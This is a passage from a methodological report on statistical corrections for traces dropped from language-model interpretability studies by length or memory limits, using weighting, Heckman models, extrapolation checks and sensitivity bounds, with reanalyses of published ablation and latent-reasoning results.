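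The type of missing data depends on the quantity being studied as well as on the traces. When a generation cap cuts off a trace, its full length is missing because it exceeds the cap. Lengths are therefore missing not at random, so survival methods include the cap in the calculation.

### Inverse-probability weighting

If a trace had a one-in-two chance of entering the analysis, then on average one similar trace went missing for each one the study kept. Inverse-probability weighting therefore counts the kept trace twice. Seaman and White (2011), in *Review of inverse probability weighting for dealing with missing data*, describe it as a common way to correct the bias from analyzing only complete cases. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of keeping trace $i$ and $y_i$ is its measurement, the weighted average over kept traces is

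$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{kept}} 1/\pi_i}.$$

In an invented example, a model writes six short traces and four long ones. The researcher shares a graphics card with other users, so the analysis of a long trace fails half the time.

| Traces | Written | Chance of keeping each | Kept | Average measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 1 |
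| Long | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |

The plain average over the eight kept traces is 0.30. The weighted average is $(6 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 2 \times 0.6)/10 = 0.36$, which is the true average if the two missing long traces resembled the two kept ones.

*Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* explains the method with six students, two of whom have not given their ages. It pairs each of these two with a student of the same sex and stage of study whose age is known. Without such a match, nobody could stand in for the student whose age is missing.

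A fixed length limit creates this problem. If the card could never handle a long trace, the chance of keeping one would be zero, and no kept trace could represent the four long ones. All six short traces would have a weight of 1, so the calculation would run without warning and give a weighted average of 0.20, the same as the unweighted one.

The missing condition is overlap, also called positivity. *Survey data integration for distribution function and quantile estimation* defines it as a positive chance of selection at every value of the recorded variables that occurs in the population. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) covers several kinds of weights designed for poor overlap, all of which still require some overlap.

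Overlap can also be weak. If the study keeps one long trace in a hundred, each one kept gets a weight of 100, so a single odd measurement can move the average. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) distinguishes gaps that arise by chance in a particular dataset from structural ones. More data would probably fill a chance gap, but a length limit creates a structural gap that generating more traces under the same limit would never fill.

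The simplest response is to narrow the target quantity. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) advises researchers whose trial enrolled only patients under 85 to apply its results only to that age group. Likewise, an interpretability study can limit its finding to traces of up to 4,000 tokens. This narrower claim is valid but doesn't answer the original question about all traces.

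### Weighting by question

Researchers might instead try weighting by question, since most questions have at least one attempt short enough to analyze. In the next invented example, a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions. The measurement is higher in long attempts, and the study drops all of them.

| Question | Short attempts | Long attempts | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
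| A | 8, averaging 0.10 | 2, averaging 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 2, averaging 0.20 | 8, averaging 0.60 | 0.52 |

The average over all 20 attempts is 0.35, but over the ten kept attempts it is 0.12. Eight of the kept attempts are at question A and two are at question B, so the researcher gives each attempt at A a weight of 10/8 and each attempt at B a weight of 10/2. The two questions now count equally, as they do in the full set, but the average rises only to 0.15.

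The rest of the error comes from differences between short and long attempts at the same question. Each kept attempt at B represents five attempts, four of which were long and had much higher values. Weighting by question would remove the error only if short and long attempts at a question had the same average. Equal averages are unlikely for any measurement related to correctness, because Feng and colleagues found that, for most models, shorter attempts at a question were more often correct.

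A check for overlap could easily miss the gap left by excluding long attempts, which appears only when the researcher checks by length as well as by question. The study kept 80% of the attempts at A and 20% of those at B, so every question has a positive chance of being represented. But a question with no short attempts gets no weight, however the researcher calculates the weights.

### Heckman's model

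Sometimes a trace's chance of entering the analysis depends on something nobody recorded. Suppose researchers build attribution graphs for many prompts and measure the share of the model's behavior that each graph explains. The software runs out of memory when a prompt activates too many features, and the researchers did not record how many features the failed prompts activated. If prompts with many active features are also harder to explain, the completed graphs overstate how well the method works, even among prompts of the same length.

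The best-known method for this situation comes from *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1979. Heckman applied the method to a model of women's labor supply that included wages, which economists could observe only for women who had jobs. He pointed out that selection by the analyst, such as including only households that stay intact, causes the same bias as selection by the people in the study.

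The model has two equations. The outcome equation describes the measurement $y_i$, and the selection equation describes whether the analysis succeeds:

$$y_i = x_i\beta + u_i, \qquad s_i = z_i\gamma + v_i, \qquad y_i \text{ is observed only if } s_i > 0.$$

The recorded variables in $x_i$, such as the length and type of the prompt, affect the measurement by amounts $\beta$. The recorded variables in $z_i$ affect the chance of success by amounts $\gamma$. The error terms $u_i$ and $v_i$ stand for everything unrecorded. Here $s_i$, which nobody observes directly, can represent how much memory is left over.

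If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are correlated, the kept cases have an average $u_i$ that differs from zero. Heckman assumed that the two errors follow a joint normal distribution. With the variance of $v_i$ set to 1, the expected measurement for a kept case is

$$x_i\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(z_i\gamma), \qquad \lambda(c) = \frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $u_i$. The height of the standard normal curve at $c$ is $\phi(c)$, and the area under the curve to the left of $c$ is $\Phi(c)$. The ratio $\lambda = \phi(c)/\Phi(c)$, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the average $v_i$ among kept cases with the same recorded variables. The table shows the resulting bias when $\rho\sigma$ is 0.1.

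| Chance of keeping the case | $\lambda$ | Bias in the kept average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 50% | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| 10% | 1.75 | +0.18 |

When success was likely anyway, the kept cases are fairly typical. When it was unlikely, only cases with an unusually high $v_i$ got through.

*Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) describes the estimation in three steps. Analysts first fit a probit model to predict from $z_i$ whether the study keeps a case. They then use the fitted values to calculate $\lambda$ for each kept case, and include it as an extra variable in the regression for $y_i$. The first step also requires $z_i$ for the dropped cases, so it is impossible if researchers deleted those cases without keeping a record.

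### Normality and the need for an extra variable

The form of the correction depends on the normality assumption, and even a small departure from normality can bias the estimate. Winship and Mare review calculations for a simpler model that estimates only an average. Wrongly assuming normality caused little bias when 75% of the sample was complete, but substantial bias in almost all cases when less than half was complete. A 5,000-word limit would keep only 22% of Qwen3-8B's AIME traces.

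The model also needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, so that it appears in $z_i$ but not in $x_i$. Without one, only the curvature of $\lambda$ separates the correction from the ordinary effects of the recorded variables. Because $\lambda$ is nearly linear over much of its range, the regression can hardly separate the two. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, concludes that in this case an ordinary regression on the kept sample is the most robust of the simple methods.

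Garlick and Hyman (2021) tested such corrections on real data in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*. From 2007, Michigan law required all students to take a college entrance exam, and the share who took it rose from 64% to 99%. They applied eight methods to the incomplete scores from before 2007 and compared the results with the nearly complete scores from afterwards. For the extra variable, they used driving distance to the nearest test center and severe weather near it around test dates.

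None of the corrections consistently beat ordinary regression. Heckman's normal model without an extra variable usually did worst, and methods with weaker assumptions did better. Most methods improved when the researchers added detailed background variables, such as earlier test scores. These results come from one dataset, and the comparison assumes that students before and after the change were alike. Winship and Mare describe somewhat better results from job training programs, where Heckman-type estimates came closer to those of randomized experiments than ordinary regression did. But the Heckman-type estimates were often still far from the experimental ones, and they changed depending on which variables were in the selection equation.

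Suitable extra variables are often impossible to find, so some newer methods do without one. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) drops the normality assumption and allows a more flexible selection equation, but it still needs assumptions about how selection works.

### What could serve as the extra variable

Question difficulty can't serve as the extra variable, because harder questions make traces longer and probably also change what happens inside the model. Model size can't either, because a larger model needs more memory but also has different activations and may reason differently.

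A randomly assigned memory limit could provide random variation in which traces are left out, for use in a selection model. DiNardo, Matsudaira and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Proactive Proposal for Dealing with Attrition*, recommend that survey researchers plan for similar variation in advance, for example by randomly choosing which participants to pursue more intensively. They tested the idea on a housing experiment that had in effect done this, and got estimates similar to those from complete administrative records.

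Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 traces, of which 600 have up to 4,000 tokens, 300 have between 4,000 and 16,000, and 100 are longer. The laboratory sends a random third of the traces to cards that can handle up to 16,000 tokens and the rest to cards that can handle up to 4,000. It then has measurements for all 600 short traces and about 100 of the medium ones.

Because the laboratory knows each trace's length and its chance of being kept, it doesn't need Heckman's model. It can give each medium trace a weight of 3, so that the kept traces represent 900 of the 1,000. Random assignment created overlap between kept and omitted traces from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but reweighting can't account for the 100 longest traces.

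The way a computing cluster allocates jobs could have the same effect if it sends each trace to whichever card is free, but not if researchers request larger cards for traces they expect to be long or important. The choice of card must also leave the measurement unchanged. If the smaller cards store numbers less precisely, for example, the allocation could affect the outcome directly.

### When length alone decides

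Heckman's model adds little when a study applies a fixed limit to recorded trace lengths. The model corrects for unrecorded influences on selection, but here recorded length alone determines which traces the study keeps. The study keeps either all or none of the traces of a given length, so those it keeps are typical of that length. Each kept trace had a selection probability of 1, so $\lambda$ is zero and the correction disappears.

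A curve of the measurement against length is still correct up to the limit, so the only problem left is how to extend it.

A researcher could leave length out of the outcome equation, so that the differences between long and short attempts at a question become part of $u_i$, where the correction term could account for them. But Heckman's assumptions would then imply that the measurement keeps changing with length at the same rate beyond the limit as below it. This is still extrapolation, and it is harder to check than a line on a graph.

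### Extending a trend past the limit

Medical researchers have a similar problem with children's blood pressure, which a large American health survey does not measure below age 8. In *Accounting for Missing Data in Public Health Research*, Zivich, Shook-Sa and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate the average for ages 2 to 17. Children under 8 made up 34% of the weighted sample, and blood pressure rises with age.

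| Method | Estimated average (mm Hg) |
|---|---|
| Measured children only | 104.7 |
| Straight line fitted to ages 8 to 17 and extended to younger ages | 101.6 |
| Published figures used for ages 2 to 7 | 100.5 |

Extending the line removed most of the difference between the first and last estimates. The remaining 1.1 mm Hg is medically small but 2.9 times the standard error of the extended line. That standard error accounts for sampling variation but not for the possibility that the line is wrong at younger ages.

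The published figures also covered ages 8 to 17, so Zivich and colleagues could compare them with the survey's measurements. The two agreed reasonably well, though the survey averages were consistently lower at ages 15 to 17. The researchers acknowledge that agreement at the measured ages can't show that the figures are right for younger children.

Interpretability researchers rarely have an equivalent of the published figures. They might use measurements from a smaller model in the same family, whose long traces fit in memory, and compare the two models on traces below the limit. They would have to assume that the models also behave alike on longer traces. Without outside figures, they can vary the assumed value for long traces and see how the average changes.

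### Testing the trend on the longest kept traces

Researchers can test an extrapolation by holding out the longest traces they have, fitting the trend to the rest, and comparing its prediction with the measurement in the held-out traces. In an invented example, an analysis includes only traces of up to 4,000 tokens. Ablating an attention head reduces accuracy by 0.10 in traces of 1,000 tokens, and the effect grows by 0.02 with each further 1,000. A line fitted to traces of up to 3,000 tokens predicts an effect of 0.15 for held-out traces averaging 3,500, which exactly matches the measured effect.

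Suppose 60% of all traces are under the limit, with an average effect of 0.13, and the other 40% average 10,000 tokens. The table shows three possibilities for the longer traces, all consistent with the successful test.

| Beyond 4,000 tokens, the effect | Average effect in long traces | Average effect in all traces |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the same rate | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Stays at 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
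| Falls because many long traces are loops | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The hidden traces averaged only 500 tokens more than the cutoff for fitting the line, while the traces of interest average 6,000 tokens more than the analysis limit. Even perfect knowledge of the trend below the limit wouldn't determine the trend above it, because many curves can continue from a known one and the data can't rule any of them out without further assumptions. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) make this point about trials that exclude patients above a threshold in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*.

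Two findings give reason to expect that a trend in reasoning traces will change direction beyond the range it was fitted to. Most of the longest responses in Chen's study were loops, which were too rare at ordinary lengths to influence a trend. In the puzzle experiments of Shojaee and colleagues, traces grew longer with puzzle size and then became shorter, so a line fitted to the smaller puzzles would have wrongly predicted that traces keep getting longer for the largest ones.

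A failed test is more informative than a successful one, because a trend that breaks down at 3,500 tokens is unlikely to predict results at 10,000 well. Researchers can also repeat the test with lower cutoffs, such as fitting the line to traces of up to 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. If the errors grow quickly with distance from the cutoff, predictions far beyond the limit are unreliable.

When traces finished but didn't fit in memory, researchers can still use their text to test whether trends continue past the length limit. They can take a visible property, such as the share of sentences that express doubt, fit its trend to traces under 4,000 tokens, and compare the extended line with the text of longer traces. If the trend in the text bends after 4,000 tokens, a straight-line extrapolation of a related internal measurement is hard to defend. If it doesn't bend, the trend in the internal measurement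 may still change, because a model can write similar sentences while its activations differ.

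## Testing how far a conclusion depends on the missing traces

Researchers can't check how a trend continues beyond the analysis limit, but they can calculate how much the dropped traces would have to differ from the kept ones to change a conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. If a conclusion holds under every plausible assumption about the dropped traces, leaving them out did little harm. If a small difference would overturn it, the study supports only a claim about the kept traces.

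### Sensitivity analysis in clinical trials

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial before their final measurement. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) explains that researchers can test assumptions about the outcomes they observed, for example by checking how well a regression fits, but not assumptions about the outcomes they never observed. Several models of those missing outcomes may fit the observed data equally well. The report therefore calls for sensitivity analysis to be "a mandatory component of reporting".

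International standards for drug trials take a similar approach. The ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) asks researchers to define the target quantity first, then choose a main analysis, then vary its assumptions while keeping the target quantity the same. It recommends varying the assumptions in a structured way, because changing several at once makes it hard to tell which one affected the result.

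Newer guidelines apply this to trial plans and reports. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that even a complete-case analysis typically relies on unverifiable assumptions. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to state and justify their assumptions about missing data for every outcome.

These analyses have affected decisions about drugs. *Strategies to Assess the Impact of Informative Missingness in Regulatory Submissions* (American Statistical Association, 2026) describes a 2012 meeting at which advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted against a new use of the blood thinner rivaroxaban. FDA reviewers had shown that the drug's benefit lost statistical significance under a different assumption about patients with incomplete follow-up.

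A later committee voted 10 to 2 against the lung cancer drug sotorasib, mainly because patients had dropped out early at unequal rates. Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* that 13% of the trial's control group never received their assigned drug, compared with 1.2% of the sotorasib group. They add that unequal dropout biases a comparison only when the patients who leave have different prospects from those who stay.

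### Worst-case bounds

The simplest sensitivity analysis assumes nothing about the dropped traces. Suppose a study dropped 20% of all traces, and 70% of the kept traces show some mechanism. If none of the dropped traces show the mechanism, the overall share is $0.8 \times 70\% = 56\%$. If all of them do, it is $56\% + 20\% = 76\%$. The true share must lie between these two values, which researchers often call Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

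In general, if a share $p$ of kept traces show the mechanism and the study dropped a share $d$ of all traces, the bounds are

$$(1-d)\,p \quad\text{and}\quad (1-d)\,p + d.$$

The distance between them is $d$, so generating more traces under the same limit doesn't narrow them. The table keeps $p$ at 70%.

| Share dropped | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 68% | 71% |
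| 20% | 56% | 76% |
| 31% | 48% | 79% |
| 50% | 35% | 85% |
| 78% | 15% | 93% |

Researchers can safely claim that most traces show the mechanism if the study dropped no more than about 28% of them. These figures don't account for sampling error, so researchers would also need a confidence interval around the bounds.

The method works only for measurements with a known minimum and maximum. Kurtosis, which Bogdan and colleagues used to find receiver heads, has no fixed maximum, so a few extreme dropped traces could raise the average by any amount. A change in probability can range from −1 to +1, so its bounds are twice as far apart as those for a share. If the kept mean is +0.10 and the study dropped 20% of traces, the overall mean could be anywhere from −0.12 to +0.28.

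### Delta adjustment and tipping points

Worst-case bounds include extreme cases that nobody may believe. Delta adjustment instead assumes that the dropped traces differ from the kept ones by a chosen amount $\delta$, and repeats the calculation for a range of values. The National Research Council describes this as a pattern-mixture model, because the overall average is a mixture of the averages for observed and missing cases. From the bias identity given earlier,

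$$\text{overall mean} = \text{kept mean} + d\,\delta.$$

In the earlier example, where the kept traces have a mean of 0.10 and 20% of traces are dropped, the tipping point for the sign of the effect is $\delta = -0.10/0.2 = -0.5$.

The result usually loses statistical significance before it changes sign. A diabetes trial reported in *Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy* (2022) calculated that tipping point as

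$$\delta = \frac{1.96 \times SE - \tau}{f},$$

where $\tau$ is the estimated effect, $SE$ is its standard error and $f$ is the share of missing cases. If the standard error in the trace example is 0.03, the result loses significance at $\delta = -0.21$. A researcher should therefore say which conclusion a tipping point refers to.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a large enough shift could push the assumed share below 0% or above 100%. The council suggests shifting the odds instead. If 70% of kept traces show a mechanism, the odds are 7 to 3. Halving the odds for dropped traces gives 7 to 6, which means 54% of them would show the mechanism, and the overall share would be 67%.

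The value of $\delta$ also depends on the starting point. In the previous section's example, 60% of traces were under the limit, with an average ablation effect of 0.13, and a fitted line predicted 0.28 for the rest. The overall effect reaches zero when the long traces average −0.195, which is a shift of −0.325 from the kept average or −0.475 from the line's prediction. The tipping point is the same either way, but someone who believed the trend would consider the finding more robust than someone who ignored it.

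A comparison between two groups needs a separate $\delta$ for each group. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) describes a two-way analysis for the evoke and evoke+ trials to find combinations of shifts that would change the conclusion. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* (2026) notes that shifts in opposite directions are more likely to affect the estimated difference than shifts in the same direction.

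But shifts in the same direction can matter nearly as much as opposite shifts when the groups lose very different shares of traces. In the earlier example, a cap removes 5% of correct traces and 50% of wrong ones, and the kept traces average 0.5 and 0.3. The difference between the groups disappears if the dropped traces in both groups average 0.44 higher than the kept ones. It also disappears if the dropped correct traces average 0.36 lower than the kept ones and the dropped wrong traces average 0.36 higher. A researcher studying correct and wrong traces should therefore test both patterns.

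Researchers may not know how soon traces that reach a generation cap would have finished. Oodally and colleagues describe a method that fits a formula to the observed times, then multiplies the rate of events after censoring (here, the rate at which traces finish after the cap) by $\delta$. If the main analysis predicts that a share $s$ of capped traces would still be unfinished at some later length, the adjusted share is $s^\delta$.

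Suppose 30% of traces reach a cap of 4,000 tokens, and the formula predicts that half of those would finish by 8,000, bringing the total finished to 85%. If capped traces finish at half the predicted rate, $0.5^{0.5} \approx 71\%$ of them are still running at 8,000 tokens, and the total falls to 79%. This tests the assumption about capped traces, but the result still depends on the formula.

### Lee bounds for interventions that change which traces finish

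In the earlier steering example, 70 of the 100 responses finished without steering, and 63 of those were correct. With steering, 90 finished and 73 of those were correct. Accuracy among finished responses fell from 0.90 to 0.81 only because steering changed which ones finished.

The economist David Lee published a method for this problem in 2009. He studied whether job training raised wages, which researchers could observe only for people with jobs. Training may also help people find jobs, so trained and untrained workers are not directly comparable. Lee calculated bounds on the effect for people who would have a job with or without training. For steering, the equivalent group is the responses that would finish with or without steering.

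The method assumes monotonicity, which here means that steering may help a response finish but never stops one that would otherwise have finished. Under this assumption, all 70 responses that finished without steering belong to the group that finishes either way. With steering, this group makes up 70 of the 90 finished responses, but the researcher doesn't know which 70.

- **Highest possible accuracy:** the 20 extra responses include all 17 wrong ones. The other 70 are all correct, so accuracy is 1.00.
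- **Lowest possible accuracy:** the 20 extra responses are all correct. Of the other 70, 53 are correct, so accuracy is 0.76.

Accuracy without steering is 0.90, so the effect of steering on accuracy is between −0.14 and +0.10. This range includes the true effect of zero, so a researcher who calculated it would not conclude that steering does harm.

The gap between Lee's bounds depends on how much the intervention changes the number of finished responses. If steering left that number at 70, there would be no extra responses to remove and the two bounds would be the same. But without monotonicity, the number could stay at 70 even if steering made some responses finish and stopped others from finishing.

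Dropping the monotonicity assumption also widens the bounds in the example. As few as 60 questions might finish under both conditions, since $70 + 90 - 100 = 60$, and the effect on them could range from −0.28 to +0.12.

Monotonicity may often fail for interventions on language models. Steering that shortens traces on average may still lengthen some of them, and ablation could cause loops on some questions and early stopping on others. Researchers can check for this by looking for questions whose traces finish only without the intervention. If the model samples its text at random, they need several runs per question to separate an effect on finishing from chance. If the model always gives the same response to a question under a given condition, they can see which questions have finished traces in both conditions and don't need bounds for that group.

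The ICH calls a group defined this way a principal stratum and says that studying one usually requires strong assumptions. It also warns against a shortcut similar to comparing only the finished responses under each condition.

### The ablation test in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues reported enough detail about their ablation experiment for a rough sensitivity analysis. They chose 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved 10 to 90% of the time and ran the model 16 times on each, which gives 512 responses per condition. They capped each response at 16,384 tokens. They also write the cap as $2^{16}$, which is 65,536, but they give 16,384 repeatedly, so the exponent is probably a misprint for 14.

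The researchers removed the receiver heads, which had the highest kurtosis scores, and compared the result with removing the same number of control heads from each layer. They chose most controls at random. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were receiver heads, so they used the lowest-scoring heads as controls, and some heads were in both groups. This overlap probably made the two conditions more alike.

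| Heads removed | Treatment of unfinished responses | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Counted as wrong | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | Counted as wrong | 27.7% | 37.3% |
| 512 | Omitted | 29% | 39% |

The intact model's accuracy was 64.1%, and removing 128 heads made no significant difference. With 512 heads removed, the difference between receiver and control heads was significant ($p = 0.02$) whether the researchers counted unfinished responses as wrong or omitted them.

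If the goal is to measure success within the cap, no outcome is missing and the first result needs no correction. Neither result directly measures how accurate the model would be without a cap, because that depends on how the unfinished responses would have ended.

The paper doesn't give the number of unfinished responses, but we can roughly estimate their share from the two accuracy figures. If all responses form one pool, accuracy among finished responses equals overall accuracy divided by the share that finished. For receiver heads, $27.7/29 = 0.955$, so about 4.5% were unfinished. For control heads, the estimate is 4.4%. Because the paper rounds the accuracies among finished responses (29% and 39%) to whole numbers, the true unfinished shares could be roughly 3 to 6%.

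In the case least favorable to the finding, every unfinished response without receiver heads would have been correct, and every unfinished response without control heads would have been wrong. If 4.5% of responses were unfinished in each condition, accuracy without receiver heads would rise to 32.2%, still 5.1 percentage points below accuracy without control heads. If 6.3% were unfinished, the highest share that rounding allows, the gap would still be 3.3 points.

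The next table shows the difference in percentage points under other assumptions, with 4.5% unfinished in each condition.

| Unfinished responses without receiver heads | Control: none correct | Control: 39% correct | Control: all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | 9.6 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| 29% correct | 8.3 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| All correct | 5.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |

Statistical significance is less secure. The reported test statistic of 2.55 for a difference of 9.6 points implies a standard error of about 3.8 points. If the standard error stayed the same, the difference would have to be at least 7.7 points to remain significant at the 5% level. Two of the nine combinations in the table give a smaller difference.

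For the result to lose significance, about 10 of the estimated 23 unfinished responses without receiver heads would have to be correct, even if no unfinished control responses were. That is about 43%, compared with 29% among the finished responses. This seems unlikely, because long responses are usually less accurate and some of the unfinished ones may have been stuck in loops.

The estimate of 3 to 6% could be too low. The significance tests compared averages across the 32 problems, so the researchers may have calculated accuracy separately for each problem. If many unfinished responses came from problems that the ablated model never solved, omitting them would have left those problems at 0% and barely changed the average. But the sign would reverse only if more than 9.6% of all responses without receiver heads were unfinished and would have been correct, which is hard to believe if the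 unfinished responses came mainly from problems the model never solved.

According to the National Research Council, one warning sign that missing data have undermined a trial is a share of missing cases two to three times the difference in success rates. Here the estimated share is only about half the difference, and it is similar in both conditions. The result for 256 heads is more fragile because the difference is only 3.9 points. If about 4% of those responses were unfinished, the least favorable case could reverse the result, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for that condition with unfinished responses omitted.

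This analysis covers only the responses lost to the cap. The researchers also excluded problems that the intact model almost always solved or almost always failed, so the bounds do not apply to the effect of removing receiver heads on those problems.

### Choosing a plausible δ

A tipping point is useful only if researchers can judge whether the dropped traces could differ by that much. Clinical researchers often skip this step. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* (2021) found that only two of nine trials using delta adjustment gave any justification for their values.

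Interpretability researchers can start by comparing the tipping point with differences they have already measured. Suppose an ablation effect averages 0.12 in the shorter half of kept traces and 0.08 in the longer half. A tipping point of −0.5 is more than twelve times the size of that difference, so the dropped traces would have to be very different from the longest kept ones. This comparison is less reassuring if many of the dropped traces are loops, which rarely occur at ordinary lengths.

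Researchers can still check whether a finished trace reached the correct answer, even when it is too long for internal measurements. In Chen's data for Nemotron Nano, a limit of 8,192 tokens would remove responses that were correct 53 to 70% of the time and keep responses that were correct about 98% of the time or more. For accuracy, $\delta$ is therefore roughly −0.3 to −0.45. An internal measurement closely related to correctness might differ by a similar proportion of its range, so large values of $\delta$ may be realistic.

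How large a difference matters depends on the claim. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (2026), a paper on patients' own reports of their health, recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that is important to patients instead of using a fixed cutoff. Interpretability has no equivalent standard. A shift that leaves an effect positive may still matter if it makes the effect too small to support the proposed mechanism.

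Researchers should choose the range before they see the results, since it's easy afterwards to call an inconvenient value implausible. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial* (2021) does this for a study of speech therapy. It commits the researchers to calling the result equivocal if a plausible $\delta$ would overturn it. Interpretability researchers could make the same commitment after counting the traces they dropped but before measuring the ones they kept.

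### Are wide bounds uninformative?

Reporting a single figure of 70% means assuming that dropped traces show the mechanism as often as kept ones. Without that assumption the range is wider, and readers may find bounds of 56 to 76% too vague to be useful and bounds of 15 to 93% almost worthless. Researchers who find the assumption too strong can narrow the range with a weaker one. The table shows how far the range narrows in the example with 20% of traces dropped.

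| Assumption about dropped traces | Overall share with the mechanism |
|---|---|
| None | 56 to 76% |
| They show it no more often than kept traces | 56 to 70% |
| Half were lost by chance and resemble kept traces | 63 to 73% |
| They show it exactly as often as kept traces | 70% |

The third row might apply if half the lost traces failed because another program was using the graphics card. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2026) develops bounds for this kind of mixture and shows how to turn them into tipping points.

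Extreme assumptions also deserve less weight than reasonable ones. The National Research Council advises researchers to keep their main conclusion if the only assumptions that contradict it are fairly extreme. The *Thought Anchors* result is an example, because the case that removes its significance requires unfinished responses to do unusually well in one condition and badly in the other.

The objection is stronger when a study drops most of its traces. If it drops 78% of them, the share of all traces that show the mechanism could still be anywhere from 15% to 70%, even if dropped traces show it no more often than kept ones. The researcher can then describe the mechanism in short traces, but can't say whether most of the model's traces show it.

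## Reported findings that may differ on long traces

Few interpretability studies report their findings separately for short and long traces. When researchers varied length, they recovered a model's hidden reasoning steps less often in longer solutions and identified different receiver heads in longer traces, although the evidence on heads is weak. Two other findings held up on harder problems, which often have longer traces. The remaining findings come from a narrow range of conditions, so the reasons to expect them to change on long traces are based on argument rather than measurement.

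### Measured change: latent reasoning steps

A latent reasoning model feeds its final-layer activations back in as the next input several times before writing its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether the steps of a written solution can be found in those activations. They trained small models to solve arithmetic word problems using six latent tokens per problem. Since these models write no trace, length here means the number of steps in the correct written solution.

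The researchers translated each latent token into its ten closest vocabulary entries, using the matrix that normally turns a model's final activations into words. They then searched backwards from the answer. If the last step of a solution was 30 + 40 = 70, for example, 30 and 40 had to appear at earlier positions or in the question. A solution counted as recovered only if the search found every step.

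In a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, searching the latent tokens recovered a valid solution for 93% of correct answers. As a control, the researchers searched each model's latent tokens for solutions to unrelated problems and found one only 2 to 8% of the time. But most of the solutions behind the 93% average were short, and recovery fell steeply beyond three steps. A model trained with a second method, CODI, showed the same pattern.

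| Model | Recovered, two steps | Recovered, five steps | Five steps, if each step were as easy to find as in two-step solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Coconut | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| GPT-2 with CODI | 85% | 20% | 67% |

The last column is a rough calculation. Some decline is inevitable because a longer solution has more steps to miss. For CODI, a recovery rate of 85% over two steps implies about 92% per step, which gives $0.92^5$, or about 67%, over five steps. The real figures are much lower, so individual steps must be harder to find in longer solutions.

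Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the models have a limited capacity to hold longer solutions. This is plausible because a five-step solution has to fit into the same six latent tokens as a two-step one. But their error analysis found that the search sometimes fails for other reasons. One model added three numbers at once instead of in two steps, and another apparent failure arose because the model stored 30% as 30 instead of 30/100. Both problems have more chances to occur in longer solutions.

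*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* supports the capacity explanation. It studied a CODI model on a task with only one valid solution per problem and a small set of possible integers, which rules out most of these search failures. The model encoded the intermediate results of problems with fewer than three steps, but not the middle results of longer ones.

The published figures also leave out wrong answers, for which recovery was much lower (24 to 36% across the four models, against 65 to 93% for correct ones). If the models fail more often on long solutions, including wrong answers would make the decline steeper. Solutions of more than five steps are missing because there were fewer than three correct answers to analyze, not because memory ran out.

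Researchers could test the capacity explanation by training models with more latent tokens for longer problems and checking whether recovery improves. The result might still not apply to models that write out their reasoning, because those can use as many tokens as they need.

### Measured change, weak evidence: receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues claim that certain heads, called receiver heads, consistently concentrate their attention on a few sentences, and that these heads tend to favor the same sentences. Heads' scores on two halves of the problems had a correlation of 0.67, which supports the first claim, although each half contained only five problems. For the second claim, the sentence scores of the top 16 heads had an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads already had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

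The paper also claims that the favored sentences mostly state plans, express doubt or check earlier work. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but received little attention from these heads. Both claims rest on 20 traces averaging 4,208 tokens, and the paper doesn't break the results down by length.

According to an appendix to the paper, a sentence's position affects its score in two opposing ways. A head's attention weights at each token add up to 1, so earlier sentences share a fixed amount. Around sentence 20, a head might split its attention evenly between two important earlier sentences, while around sentence 100 it might split it among ten, so that each receives a tenth instead of half. This lowers the scores of late sentences, which have to share attention with many others from the start. But heads also attend more to nearby text, which raises the scores of late sentences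 because all the text after them is close by.

The researchers see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. They looked for signs that position had invalidated their findings and found none, but they corrected for position only by ignoring attention between sentences very close together. Both effects change with trace length, and different types of sentence tend to occur in different places, with self-checks mostly in the second half. The ranking of sentence types could therefore change in a 20,000-token trace even if the heads worked the same way.

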